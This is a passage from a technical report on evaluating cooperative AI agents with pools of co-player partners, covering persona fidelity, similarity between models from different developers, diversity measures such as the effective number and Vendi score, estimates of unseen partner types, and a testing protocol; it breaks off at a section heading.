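The first three partners play almost identically. With equal weights, three quarters of this pool would be almost unconditional cooperators. The trusting persona can be dropped, but the selfish one needs rewriting, because otherwise the pool has no partner that exploits others. In tests that involve conversation, two partners that make the same moves may both be worth keeping if one is much more persuasive.

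To check for drift, the evaluator can compare the same rate early and late in a match. If the vengeful partner splits after 12% of thefts in the first 50 rounds and after 50% in the last 50, it has become less vengeful. If a persona's rule depends on the whole history, the evaluator should compare the partner's moves with what the rule prescribes at that point. The studies here reveal little about how fast moves drift, because Abdulhai and colleagues measured dialogue and the Split or Steal sessions lasted only 15 rounds. Repeating the persona before every move is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough to prevent drift.

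### Softened villains

Hostile partners are the hardest to get from a persona. Developers train their models to be helpful and harmless, and Abdulhai and colleagues note that this encourages a cheerful manner that conflicts with disagreeable roles. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, trace the problem to the step that turns a language model into an assistant. A model first learns to continue text by many different people, but after this step it writes mostly in one voice. In their experiments, assistant models predicted their own replies far better than those of real people, while the original models predicted both about equally well. This would help explain why roles become softer, but the experiments didn't test hostile roles.

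Models don't always refuse to be unpleasant, as the hostile replies from GPT-4o and Qwen in the PersonaWeaver experiments show. It is harder to tell whether their actions match their words. The self-interested characters in Split or Steal mostly split, but that doesn't prove the model made them less selfish, because a selfish player can also gain by cooperating in a repeated game if the co-player might retaliate. A better test is to tell the model that its co-player will split whatever happens. Stealing then earns 5 points a round instead of 3, so a character who keeps splitting is not following its selfish persona.

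If a partner prompted to play a villain rarely steals and the evaluator doesn't notice, the pool can make a vulnerable agent look safe. A focal agent that always splits earns nothing with a partner who always steals. If the partner steals in only 20% of rounds, the same agent earns an average of 2.4 points a round, and the evaluator may conclude that it copes well with hostile partners. The pool also lacks partners who make threats, or who make friendly promises and then steal. Outright refusals need a separate entry in the results because the partner chose neither to split nor to steal.

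One solution is to let a script choose the moves and have the language model write only the messages. The partner then steals whenever its rule requires, and the evaluator can vary the conversation separately. The messages also need checking, because agents running on Ministral in the Split or Steal sessions often ended their messages by announcing their decision, which would ruin any attempt at deception.

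Kang and colleagues propose another option, the *tandem model*. A model without assistant training writes several possible replies, and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it. They report that this gave the best overall combination of accuracy and diversity in predicting what people say next in recorded conversations. They didn't test hostile play, and an assistant model that tends to avoid hostility might pick the politest reply.

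## Do models from different developers behave differently enough?

An evaluator who doubts that personas change a model's moves can instead use models from several companies, and adding one takes little more than a new account. But if ten such models mostly act alike, the pool has only a few distinct partners.

### Why models might converge

Developers train their models on much of the same web text. They then use preference training, which rewards the answers that raters like best, and most developers want raters to favor similar qualities, such as politeness and helpfulness. Some of the training text also comes from other companies' models, either because developers generate it on purpose or because the web now contains a lot of it.

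Preference training can also make models behave differently, because each company chooses its own raters and rules. Companies may disagree about whether a model should forgive a betrayal, even though they agree on the answer to an arithmetic problem. Affonso's explanation for his results is that training on shared text gives models similar strategic skill, while company-specific training gives them different attitudes to cooperation. He compared only finished models, so his study can't test this explanation.

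### Similar answers and shared mistakes

The best-known evidence for similarity is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. An embedding model then scored how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and model-written training text as possible causes, but say the exact ones remain unclear.

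Most of that gap may just come from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so two models could score near the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues report without ever expressing the same idea.

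Schaeffer and colleagues still find some excess similarity. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. But the 61.2% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence about different developers. There is also no human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three developers for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people might use this very old metaphor just as often.

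Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models on about 12,000 others. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the larger group, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

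Independent test-takers would also agree on errors more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. In the smaller group, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 percentage points more agreement on errors, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore produce a less varied set than one would expect from the number of companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

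Models that give similar answers and make similar errors may still behave differently in games. For example, two models can write the same metaphor and fail the same exam question, but one may forgive a betrayal while the other retaliates.

### Differences in games

Affonso's 25 models were fairly similar in coordination skill, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates varied enormously.

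The developer's name is still an unreliable guide to how a model behaves. Four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so a pool with all four may contain near-copies. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, but some of the gap between them and the larger ones may come from the co-players, because the Haiku models played other language models as well as scripts and the larger ones played only scripts.

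Models with similar average cooperation rates can also react very differently to a defection. In the last tournament Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, three small models from 2024 and 2025 all cooperated more than 92% of the time. The last two columns of the table show how often each model cooperated after a round in which only one player defected.

| Model | All rounds | After the co-player defected | After the model itself defected |
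|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-flash | 92.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.7% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| claude-3-haiku | 95.8% | 62.6% | 64.7% |

These three partners would behave almost identically toward a focal agent that never defects. If the agent defected once, Claude would cooperate again more often than not, while Gemini rarely would. The exact percentages are uncertain because the tournament ran only once and defections were rare, but the gap between Gemini and the other two is large.

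Changing the language of the prompt can affect a model's behavior as much as changing the developer. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models from four developers in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin. On a measure of inconsistency between languages, GPT-4o scored 0.37, Llama 3 scored 0.42 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.79. Pairs of Claude agents prompted to be cooperative had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other languages. The paper's methods section lists Gemini where the results show Claude, so it is unclear which model produced the figures reported for Claude.

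*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI in 10,000 games, always pairing a model with itself. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, doesn't change which moves are best, but it did change how much the models cooperated, often raising cooperation in one model while lowering it in another. But when no payoff was above 1, all five models were alike in one strange way, cooperating more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative.

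In both studies, some of the differences between languages may come from a mistake in the prompts. Han and colleagues took their prompts from an existing toolkit, whose Arabic and Chinese versions describe the payoffs as penalties but then tell the model to maximise its reward. Proverbio and colleagues used the same toolkit.

Developers' models also differ more in some roles than in others. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* had models write prisoner's dilemma strategies with assigned attitudes, such as cooperative or aggressive, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats this with four newer models. Cooperative strategies cooperated with each other at least 99% of the time, whichever model wrote them. Aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 0% of the time when Claude 4.6 wrote them, 8% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and 41% when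 Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so the two Google models differed more from each other than Gemini 2.5 Flash did from Claude 4.6.

In some games the best outcome requires players to act differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tend to choose the same actions by default. They adjust when the game rewards being different, but are worse than people at staying different. A pool of models from several developers may therefore be too uniform to test, for example, how well an agent divides up jobs with others without discussion.

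### The effective number of partners

A standard formula from survey statistics turns this similarity into a number. Suppose the scores from $n$ partners all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of partners correlates at $r$. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for yes-or-no votes, adding up the variances and covariances gives the variance of their average:

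$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The average of $k$ unrelated partners would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of partners:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation $r$ | 10 partners count as | 100 partners count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
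| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding 90 more models of the same sort adds almost nothing to the effective number of models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that this number can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, however many models the group has.

Researchers mostly use the formula for language models that judge other models' work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges have an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten count as 3.5 independent judges. A panel of 16 counts as about 4.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same calculation to judges from seven model families. These correlations are between judging errors, so an evaluator can't use them for partners in a game.

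### Estimating the correlation

To estimate $r$ for a pool, an evaluator can do the following.

1. Pick several focal agents and several conditions, such as different games, match lengths and cover stories. Include some agents that defect.
2. Have every partner play every focal agent in every condition, and record the focal agent's return each time.
3. For each pair of partners, calculate the correlation between their two lists of returns.
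4. Average the correlations over all pairs.

The partner's cooperation rate can replace the focal agent's return if the aim is to compare how partners behave. For yes-or-no choices, a shortcut is to compare the variance of the vote count with the variance expected from independent votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) does this for five models that classify software. The number of "yes" votes per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.378 for independent votes. The ratio of 3.1 equals $1+(5-1)r$, where $r$ is the average correlation between two models' votes. This makes $r$ about 0.52, so the five models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

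Random variation between matches makes partners look more different than they are. If half the variance in each list is noise, two identical partners will correlate at only 0.5, and ten copies of one model will count as 1.8 partners. To check for this, the evaluator can split one partner's matches into two halves and correlate them, which gives the correlation to expect from an exact duplicate.

Correlation also ignores a constant difference in how often partners cooperate. If one partner cooperates in 90%, 70% and 50% of rounds in three conditions, and another in 50%, 30% and 10%, their rates correlate perfectly although the second is much more hostile. The correlation between an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector is undefined, because neither one's cooperation rate varies. A report that gives the effective number should therefore also include a table of average cooperation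 rates.

An average over pairs can also hide groups. A pool of nine copies and one unrelated partner has an average correlation of 0.8 and counts as 1.2 partners, though it contains two distinct ones. The figure of 1.2 is correct if all ten partners have equal weight, but giving the unrelated partner half the total weight would raise it to 2.

The choice of conditions can change the answer completely. Payne and Alloui-Cros report cooperation rates for gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini in four tournaments with the same ten scripts. The two models' rates correlate at −0.99 across all four tournaments, because they moved in opposite directions in the one with very short matches. Without that tournament, the correlation is +0.85. Neither figure is very reliable, since gpt-4o-mini's rates in the other three tournaments differ by only half a percentage point. The formula also gives meaningless results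 for strongly negative correlations. At −0.99, it counts these two partners as about 200.

Sensible responses to incentives can also raise $r$. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models all contributed more to a shared fund when the fund multiplied contributions by a larger factor. Models that share this response will correlate across such conditions, even if they treat a free-rider differently. It is therefore better to report $r$ separately for each game, and for conditions with and without betrayal, than to give one figure for the whole pool.

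### When a uniform pool is accurate

A low effective number of distinct partners is a defect when the goal is to find failures, because most of the budget goes on repeating the same test. It may be correct when the goal is to estimate ordinary performance, because if the agents in use are nearly all alike, a varied pool would overweight partners the focal agent will rarely meet.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market that shows why removing the similarity between models could mislead. Every firm ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is reasonable, since an unsuitable applicant is unsuitable at every firm. But an agent that applies for jobs on someone's behalf would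 face this agreement in practice, so testing it against deliberately different recruiters would make its prospects look better than they are.

An evaluator who defends a uniform pool in this way needs evidence about which models are in use. Weights should reflect how often the focal agent will meet each model, not how many models each company sells. The weights also go out of date as companies switch models. In Affonso's data, a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would be replacing a partner that cooperates half the time with one that cooperates 6.3% of the time.

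### Ways to widen the pool

The easiest remedy is to reword the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking models to write as a startling poet made their metaphors much more varied by embedding-based measures. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. An evaluator who tries this with partners should therefore measure how much their moves vary rather than how much their wording does.

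Older models are also easy to add while companies still offer them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as especially forgiving when an opponent defects only occasionally. However, older models may misunderstand a complicated game, and their confusion can look like a distinctive strategy.

Base models have not had preference training, one likely cause of similarity between models. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that base models can also produce a wider range of voices. But their training data still includes much of the same web text, and they don't reliably follow rules or answer in the required format. The evaluator may have to present the game as a transcript for the model to continue, and discard many replies.

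Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, is the most direct way to get a language model to show a behaviour missing from the pool, such as making friendly promises and then defecting. It takes more work than the other options and may change more than intended. Affonso cites evidence that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, so each fine-tuned model needs the same checks as a new persona.

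Scripted partners and partners trained by reinforcement learning aren't affected by what makes language models similar to each other, but they can't hold a conversation. Where conversation isn't needed, adding even one such partner can help more than adding another large model. Suppose each pair of ten models correlates at 0.6, so that together they count as 1.56 uncorrelated partners. An eleventh model with the same correlation raises that to 1.57, while a scripted partner uncorrelated with any of them raises it to 1.86.

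## How can one tell whether a pool covers the behaviours that matter?

Adding an unrelated partner makes a pool more varied, but even a very varied pool can lack the partner that would expose an agent's weakness. Before measuring coverage, an evaluator has to decide what the pool should cover, such as the actions partners take, the situations the focal agent gets into, the replies different partners require, or the ways the focal agent can fail.

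A pool can cover actions very well but failures badly. For example, a pool for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma could have one partner for every possible sequence of ten moves, or $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ partners. Each partner plays its sequence whatever the focal agent does.

| What the pool should cover | Result for the 1,024 fixed sequences |
|---|---|
| Partner actions | Every possible sequence of moves |
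| Situations | Every situation that a given focal agent could get into |
| Replies required | One: always defect |
| Failures exposed | Only cooperating |

None of these partners reacts to the focal agent, so defecting never reduces the points it earns later. An agent that always defects gets the highest possible return with each of the 1,024 and averages 30 points, while tit for tat averages 21.8. If the evaluator adds one partner that plays tit for tat, the defector earns only 14 of a possible 32 points with it, but this would go unnoticed in an average over 1,025 partners.

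Failures usually matter most, but counting them requires agents to test, and nobody knows all the possible failures in advance. An evaluator can measure actions, situations and replies earlier, as substitutes. Replies are the closest substitute but the hardest to measure, because doing so requires finding the best responses. The share of filled cells in a quality-diversity archive is easier to measure, but it usually describes actions.

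### Measures of variety

*Expected action variation* is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen members of a pool act differently in the same situation. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced it as a measure that works in any game. They let the members play, then compare the members' action probabilities in the situations that come up. For partners $i$ and $k$ in situation $s$, the difference is

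$$d_{ik}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_i(a\mid s) - \pi_k(a\mid s)\big|$$

and the average over pairs and situations runs from 0 (everyone acts alike) to 1 (no two members ever choose the same action).

McKee and colleagues trained agents in populations of one to eight, and up to 16 in capture the flag. Expected action variation rose with population size in all four of their games. In Overcooked and capture the flag, agents from larger populations also played better, with a large improvement from one member to two. In an apple-harvesting game and a traffic game, agents from populations of eight earned no more than agents trained by self-play. These results are about training, so they don't directly show how well the populations would work as tests, but they do show that action variation can increase without any practical effect.

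The measure can rank two pools in the wrong order. The 1,024 fixed sequences all require the same reply, yet they score about 0.50, the most a large pool can score when there are only two moves. An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player require different replies, but a pool of just those two scores 0 because neither ever defects when they play each other.

Another common measure is the average distance between partners, calculated from embeddings of their descriptions or from records of their play. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) shows that such averages become less sensitive as variety increases, which is one reason PopGen's diversity score levelled off. Average distance also doesn't measure whether features vary independently. Suppose each partner is friendly or hostile in conversation and either cooperates or defects. Let the similarity between two partners be 1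 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither.

| Pool of four | Average distance between partners | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two friendly cooperators, two hostile defectors | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| One partner with each combination | 0.67 | 2.83 |

Only the pool with every combination contains a partner that talks nicely and then defects, but the average distance is the same for both.

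The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng propose instead, is an effective number of different items. If $K$ is the table of similarities between $n$ partners, with 1 on the diagonal, and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

This diversity measure equals $n$, the number of partners, if no two partners have anything in common, and 1 if they are all identical. Unlike a determinant, it doesn't fall to zero when the pool contains a duplicate.

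A rare partner counts for little in the Vendi score. A pool with nine copies of one partner and one unrelated partner scores only 1.38, although it contains two distinct partners. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of variants in which a setting called the *order* determines how much rare items count, and recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. With an order of 0.1, the same pool scores 1.90.

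Pool size can also distort comparisons. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that with some similarity functions, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, the Vendi score doesn't reach its true value at the usual sample sizes. Comparing pools of equal size is safer.

The choice of similarity measure matters more than the formula. If similarity is the share of rounds in which two partners make the same move, the 1,024 fixed sequences have a Vendi score of 6.3. If similarity is whether two partners have the same best response, the score is 1. Friedman and Dieng also say that the score needs a separate measure of quality. A pool of partners that are each useless in a different way could still score highly. Most importantly, the score describes only the partners in the pool, so it can't reveal that one is missing.

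### Estimating what the sample missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many animals belong to species they haven't seen. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the species that turned up exactly once. If $f_1$ of $n$ sampled partners belong to a type that occurs only once in the sample, the estimated chance that the next partner will be of a new type is

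$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose an evaluator draws 40 partners from a generator, and six of them are the only ones of their type. The estimated chance that the next partner will be of a new type is $6/40$, or 15%, because each of those six would have been new if the evaluator had drawn it last.

With 40 partners this is only a rough figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no larger than

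$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence and $n = 40$, this comes to 0.83, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 10,000 partners. The error will usually be much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of types, but an estimate of 15% still does not rule out a true value of 25%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts partners into types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the number that occur once. If two of the six one-off partners are cooks who differ only in their routes, merging them leaves four one-off partners, and the estimate falls to 10%. Treating grim trigger and always defect as one type would make the estimate too low.

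The calculation needs the raw draws, before anyone removes duplicates or picks a varied subset. In a pool without duplicates, every type occurs once, so the formula would give 100%.

One example of a type may also be too few to test an agent properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to cases that appeared in testing but less often than a required minimum.

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent might fail is the *rule of three*, which researchers use in drug safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of $n$ patients has a given side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about $3/n$. The 3 comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx \ln 20/n$, and $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3. So if an agent doesn't fail with any of 60 independently drawn partners, it could still fail with up to about 5% of the partners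 the generator produces.

This limit depends on the partners being drawn independently. If the 60 partners are ten near-copies of each of six programs, the evidence is closer to six draws, for which the upper limit is 39%. Each subgroup also has its own limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions applying the rule by age and gender. If 15 of 60 independent partners are language models, the limit for language models alone is about 18%.

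A sample of 60 is also small compared with the number of partners an agent may meet in use. A failure that affects 1% of partners would go unnoticed in 55% of such tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries. An evaluator could similarly record how often the agent fails with each partner over repeated matches.

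Evaluators rarely fix the sample size in advance. They test for a while, check the estimate and stop once it looks low enough, which makes it likely that they stop on a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester looks. It works like a bet. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least $u$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and after each test multiplies it by

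$$1 + \lambda(u - X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if test $t$ produces a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the stake. If the chance really is at least $u$, the gambler can't expect to make money, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. With $u = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$, it takes 62 tests in a row without a new failure to get there, only slightly more than the rule of three requires. One new failure would cost the gambler 95% of the money. The full method spreads the bet over many stakes and starting points. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated looks.

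All of these methods describe only the distribution that the partners came from. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between the test distribution and the distribution in deployment, but only if that difference is known. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the ecologists' methods to software testing, and his estimates likewise cover only the search space of the program that generates the test inputs.

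Suppose the generator produces only fixed sequences of moves in the prisoner's dilemma, and an evaluator draws 60. The best reply to all 60 is to defect every round. Since no type of reply occurs exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of unseen replies is 0%. An agent that always defects has no failures in the 60 games, so the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 5% on its failure rate. Both figures are right about the generator, but neither can show that the pool lacks co-players such as tit for tat, which respond to the agent's moves.

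### Partners from another source

An evaluator needs partners from another source to find out what a generator can't produce. If two generators work independently, the evaluator can use their overlap to estimate how many types both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking animals and seeing how many they catch again. If one generator produces 10 types, another produces 12, and six types come from both, the estimated total is $10 \times 12 / 6 = 20$. The two generators have found 16 types between them, so about four are missing. But two language models share too much training text to be independent, so their overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

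Partners made by another method can also change the scores greatly. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* reports an experiment with a lunar lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. Simmons, De Ath and Everson made partners by four methods, one of which gives each partner human-like reaction delays and makes it unable to notice small changes in speed or tilt.

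Agents trained by fictitious co-play averaged 280 points with new partners produced by the same method and about 183 with the delayed partners. The agents' average returns also varied more between delayed partners, with a standard deviation of more than 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 in the other three pools. Testing with only those three pools would have made the choice of partner seem almost unimportant.

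People are the obvious outside standard when the agent will work with people, and ZSC-Eval's comparison with human rankings is one way to use them. Simmons and colleagues compared behaviour directly. They had 20 people play alone, recorded 22 features such as how long each player pressed a control, and calculated the *energy distance* between people and simulated partners:

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

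$X$ and $X'$ are two random players from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the other. The delayed partners were 4.12 from the human group, and ordinary trained agents were 7.41 from it. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. So the delays brought the partners closer to people, but the partners were still easy to tell from them.

The delayed partners also varied less than people in at least one respect. The standard deviation of main-engine presses was 171 milliseconds among people and 49 among the partners, so a focal agent tested with them would meet few of the extremes of human behaviour. The human sample was small and came from the researchers' department and their colleagues, so a wider public would probably vary more. Because everyone played alone, the comparison can't show whether the partners respond to a teammate as people do.

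### Unit tests for collaborative agents

Another outside check is a list of situations a competent agent should handle, written without looking at the pool. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, did this for Overcooked by borrowing *unit tests* from software engineering. Each test sets up a specific moment in a kitchen that has an obviously correct response. In one, the agent blocks a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and passes if it moves aside. In another, the partner has stopped playing, and the agent has to take over the partner's jobs.

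The tests fall into three groups. *State* tests check whether the agent copes with an unusual situation, such as a counter full of objects, whoever the partner is. *Agent* tests check whether it copes with a certain kind of partner. *Memory* tests do the same for partners that the agent can recognise only from what they did earlier. Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because a trained agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter.

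None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. The agents are now five years old, so their scores matter less than the disagreement between the tests and average reward. Starting training episodes from situations recorded in human games generally raised the test scores, but average reward with a varied pool of 20 partners stayed the same or fell. An evaluator who saw only the pool average would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful.

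Knott and colleagues also checked their tests by running them on a hand-designed planner that they expected to be capable. It passed 86% of the state tests and 95% of the agent tests, which is reassuring because a test that a good agent fails may be a bad test. But the planner also scored 75% on the memory tests, although it has essentially no memory. An agent can therefore get most of the score on those tests without remembering anything, so they aren't a clean measure of memory.

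An evaluator can use such a list to audit a pool by checking whether at least one partner creates each situation on it. This is a stricter test than asking for variety. Knott and colleagues write that a population of random agents is "certainly diverse" but unlikely to teach an agent to work with people.

### Planted faults

The most direct way to measure whether a pool exposes failures is to test it on agents whose failures are already known. Software engineers do this with *mutation testing*, in which they put small errors into a working program and count how many their tests catch. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes treating each altered program, or *mutant*, as a species to estimate how many mutants a longer test would catch. Doing the same with co-player pools is still only a proposal.

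The evaluator would take a competent agent, make several copies with one fault each, and run the original and the copies with every co-player in the pool. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, the competent agent could be tit for tat.

| Agent | with always cooperate | with always defect | with tit for tat | with suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 9 | 30 | 25 |
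| Copy that never retaliates | 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| Copy that never forgives | 30 | 9 | 30 | 13 |

A pool with only the first three partners can't reveal the copy that never forgives, because none of them defects and then cooperates again. Suspicious tit for tat does, and with this partner the copy's return falls from 25 to 13. The 1,024 fixed sequences make the fault look like an improvement, because the unforgiving copy averages 27.0 with them and the original averages 21.8.

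Some of the differences will be due to chance if the agents or partners act randomly. With 20 partners and a 5% significance level for each, at least one false alarm is more likely than not (64% if the comparisons are independent), so the evaluator should confirm each apparent detection in new matches. If the focal agent is a language model, the evaluator can plant a fault more reliably with a program that overrides the model's move in a set situation than with an instruction to behave badly, which the model may follow only partly.

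The value of a high detection rate depends on the faults used to measure it. People who design both the partners and the faults will tend to think of the same things for both, so it helps if different people design each.

### A protocol for a small team

1. Before generating any partners, write down about ten situations and partner behaviours that the focal agent must handle, with the correct response to each.
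2. Draw 60 partners from the generator and keep them all for now. Sort them by the replies they require, and calculate the share that are the only one of their type.
3. For each item on the list, find a partner that creates the situation in actual play. A matching description is not enough.
4. Add ten partners made by a different method, and compare the pool with records of human play if there are any. Note every type or failure that the original 60 didn't produce.
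5. Have someone who hasn't worked on the pool make eight faulty copies of a competent agent. Set four of them aside.
6. Run the original agent, an unaltered duplicate and the other four copies with every partner. The difference between the original and its duplicate shows how much of the variation is noise.
7. For each fault that no partner exposes, add a partner that does. Then test the revised pool with the four copies set aside earlier.
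8. Remove duplicates, check that the smaller pool still exposes the same faults, and freeze it. Publish the list of behaviours that it is known to lack along with the scores.

Four faults are a small sample, so even if the pool exposes all of them in step 7, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could be as low as 47%. With 70 partners, ten versions of the agent and 20 matches per pairing, the whole exercise takes about 14,000 matches. At ten seconds a match, roughly what PopGen's programs took, one computer would finish in 39 hours. If a language model chose every move and each match took 110 seconds, it would take almost 18 days, so a team using language-model partners would have to run matches in parallel or run fewer repetitions.

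## How much should implausible partners count?

A pool may expose a failure that rarely matters in practice. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 out of 1 with ordinary partners, 0.6 with unusual ones and 0 with exotic ones, such as a cook who keeps moving the plates. The evaluator expects these groups to make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the partners the agent will meet. The agent's overall score is 0.864 with those weights and 0.5 with equal weights, so the same results could support releasing the agent or rejecting it.

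Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent B scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the same three groups. B averages 0.789 with the expected weights, which puts it behind A, and 0.7 with equal weights, which puts it ahead.

The expected weights are estimates of *plausibility*, or how likely the focal agent is to meet each kind of partner in use. They are never exact, but an evaluator can work out how wrong they would have to be to change the verdict. If unusual partners stay at 9%, B overtakes A only when exotic partners make up more than about 12% of encounters. Records of past use can help rule that out. If 300 independent encounters include no exotic partner, the upper limit on their share is about 1% by the rule of three, provided usage doesn't change. Equilibrium weights don't depend on how often anyone meets a partner, so they can't replace these estimates.

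Weighting partners by how often they appear isn't enough if a failure does damage that the game's points don't measure. Suppose each of A's failures with an exotic partner also does damage equivalent to losing 8 points, where a perfect episode scores 1, and B causes no such damage. A 1% chance of meeting an exotic partner is then enough to put B ahead.

### Why likely partners deserve more weight

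Testing budgets are limited, so testing an agent with partners it will never meet leaves fewer matches for testing it with common ones. Some failures with implausible partners are also uninformative. For example, almost any robot arm would fail with Fontaine and Nikolaidis's hypothetical user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way.

A more speculative worry is that developers will tune their agents to whatever the test rewards. For example, an agent that practises mostly with cooks who stand still may learn to do every job itself and then get in a competent cook's way. There isn't much evidence that this happens. Practice with clumsy partners helped in the fictitious co-play experiments, although those partners were less implausible than they looked, since people in that game often stood still too.

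### Partners with realism built in

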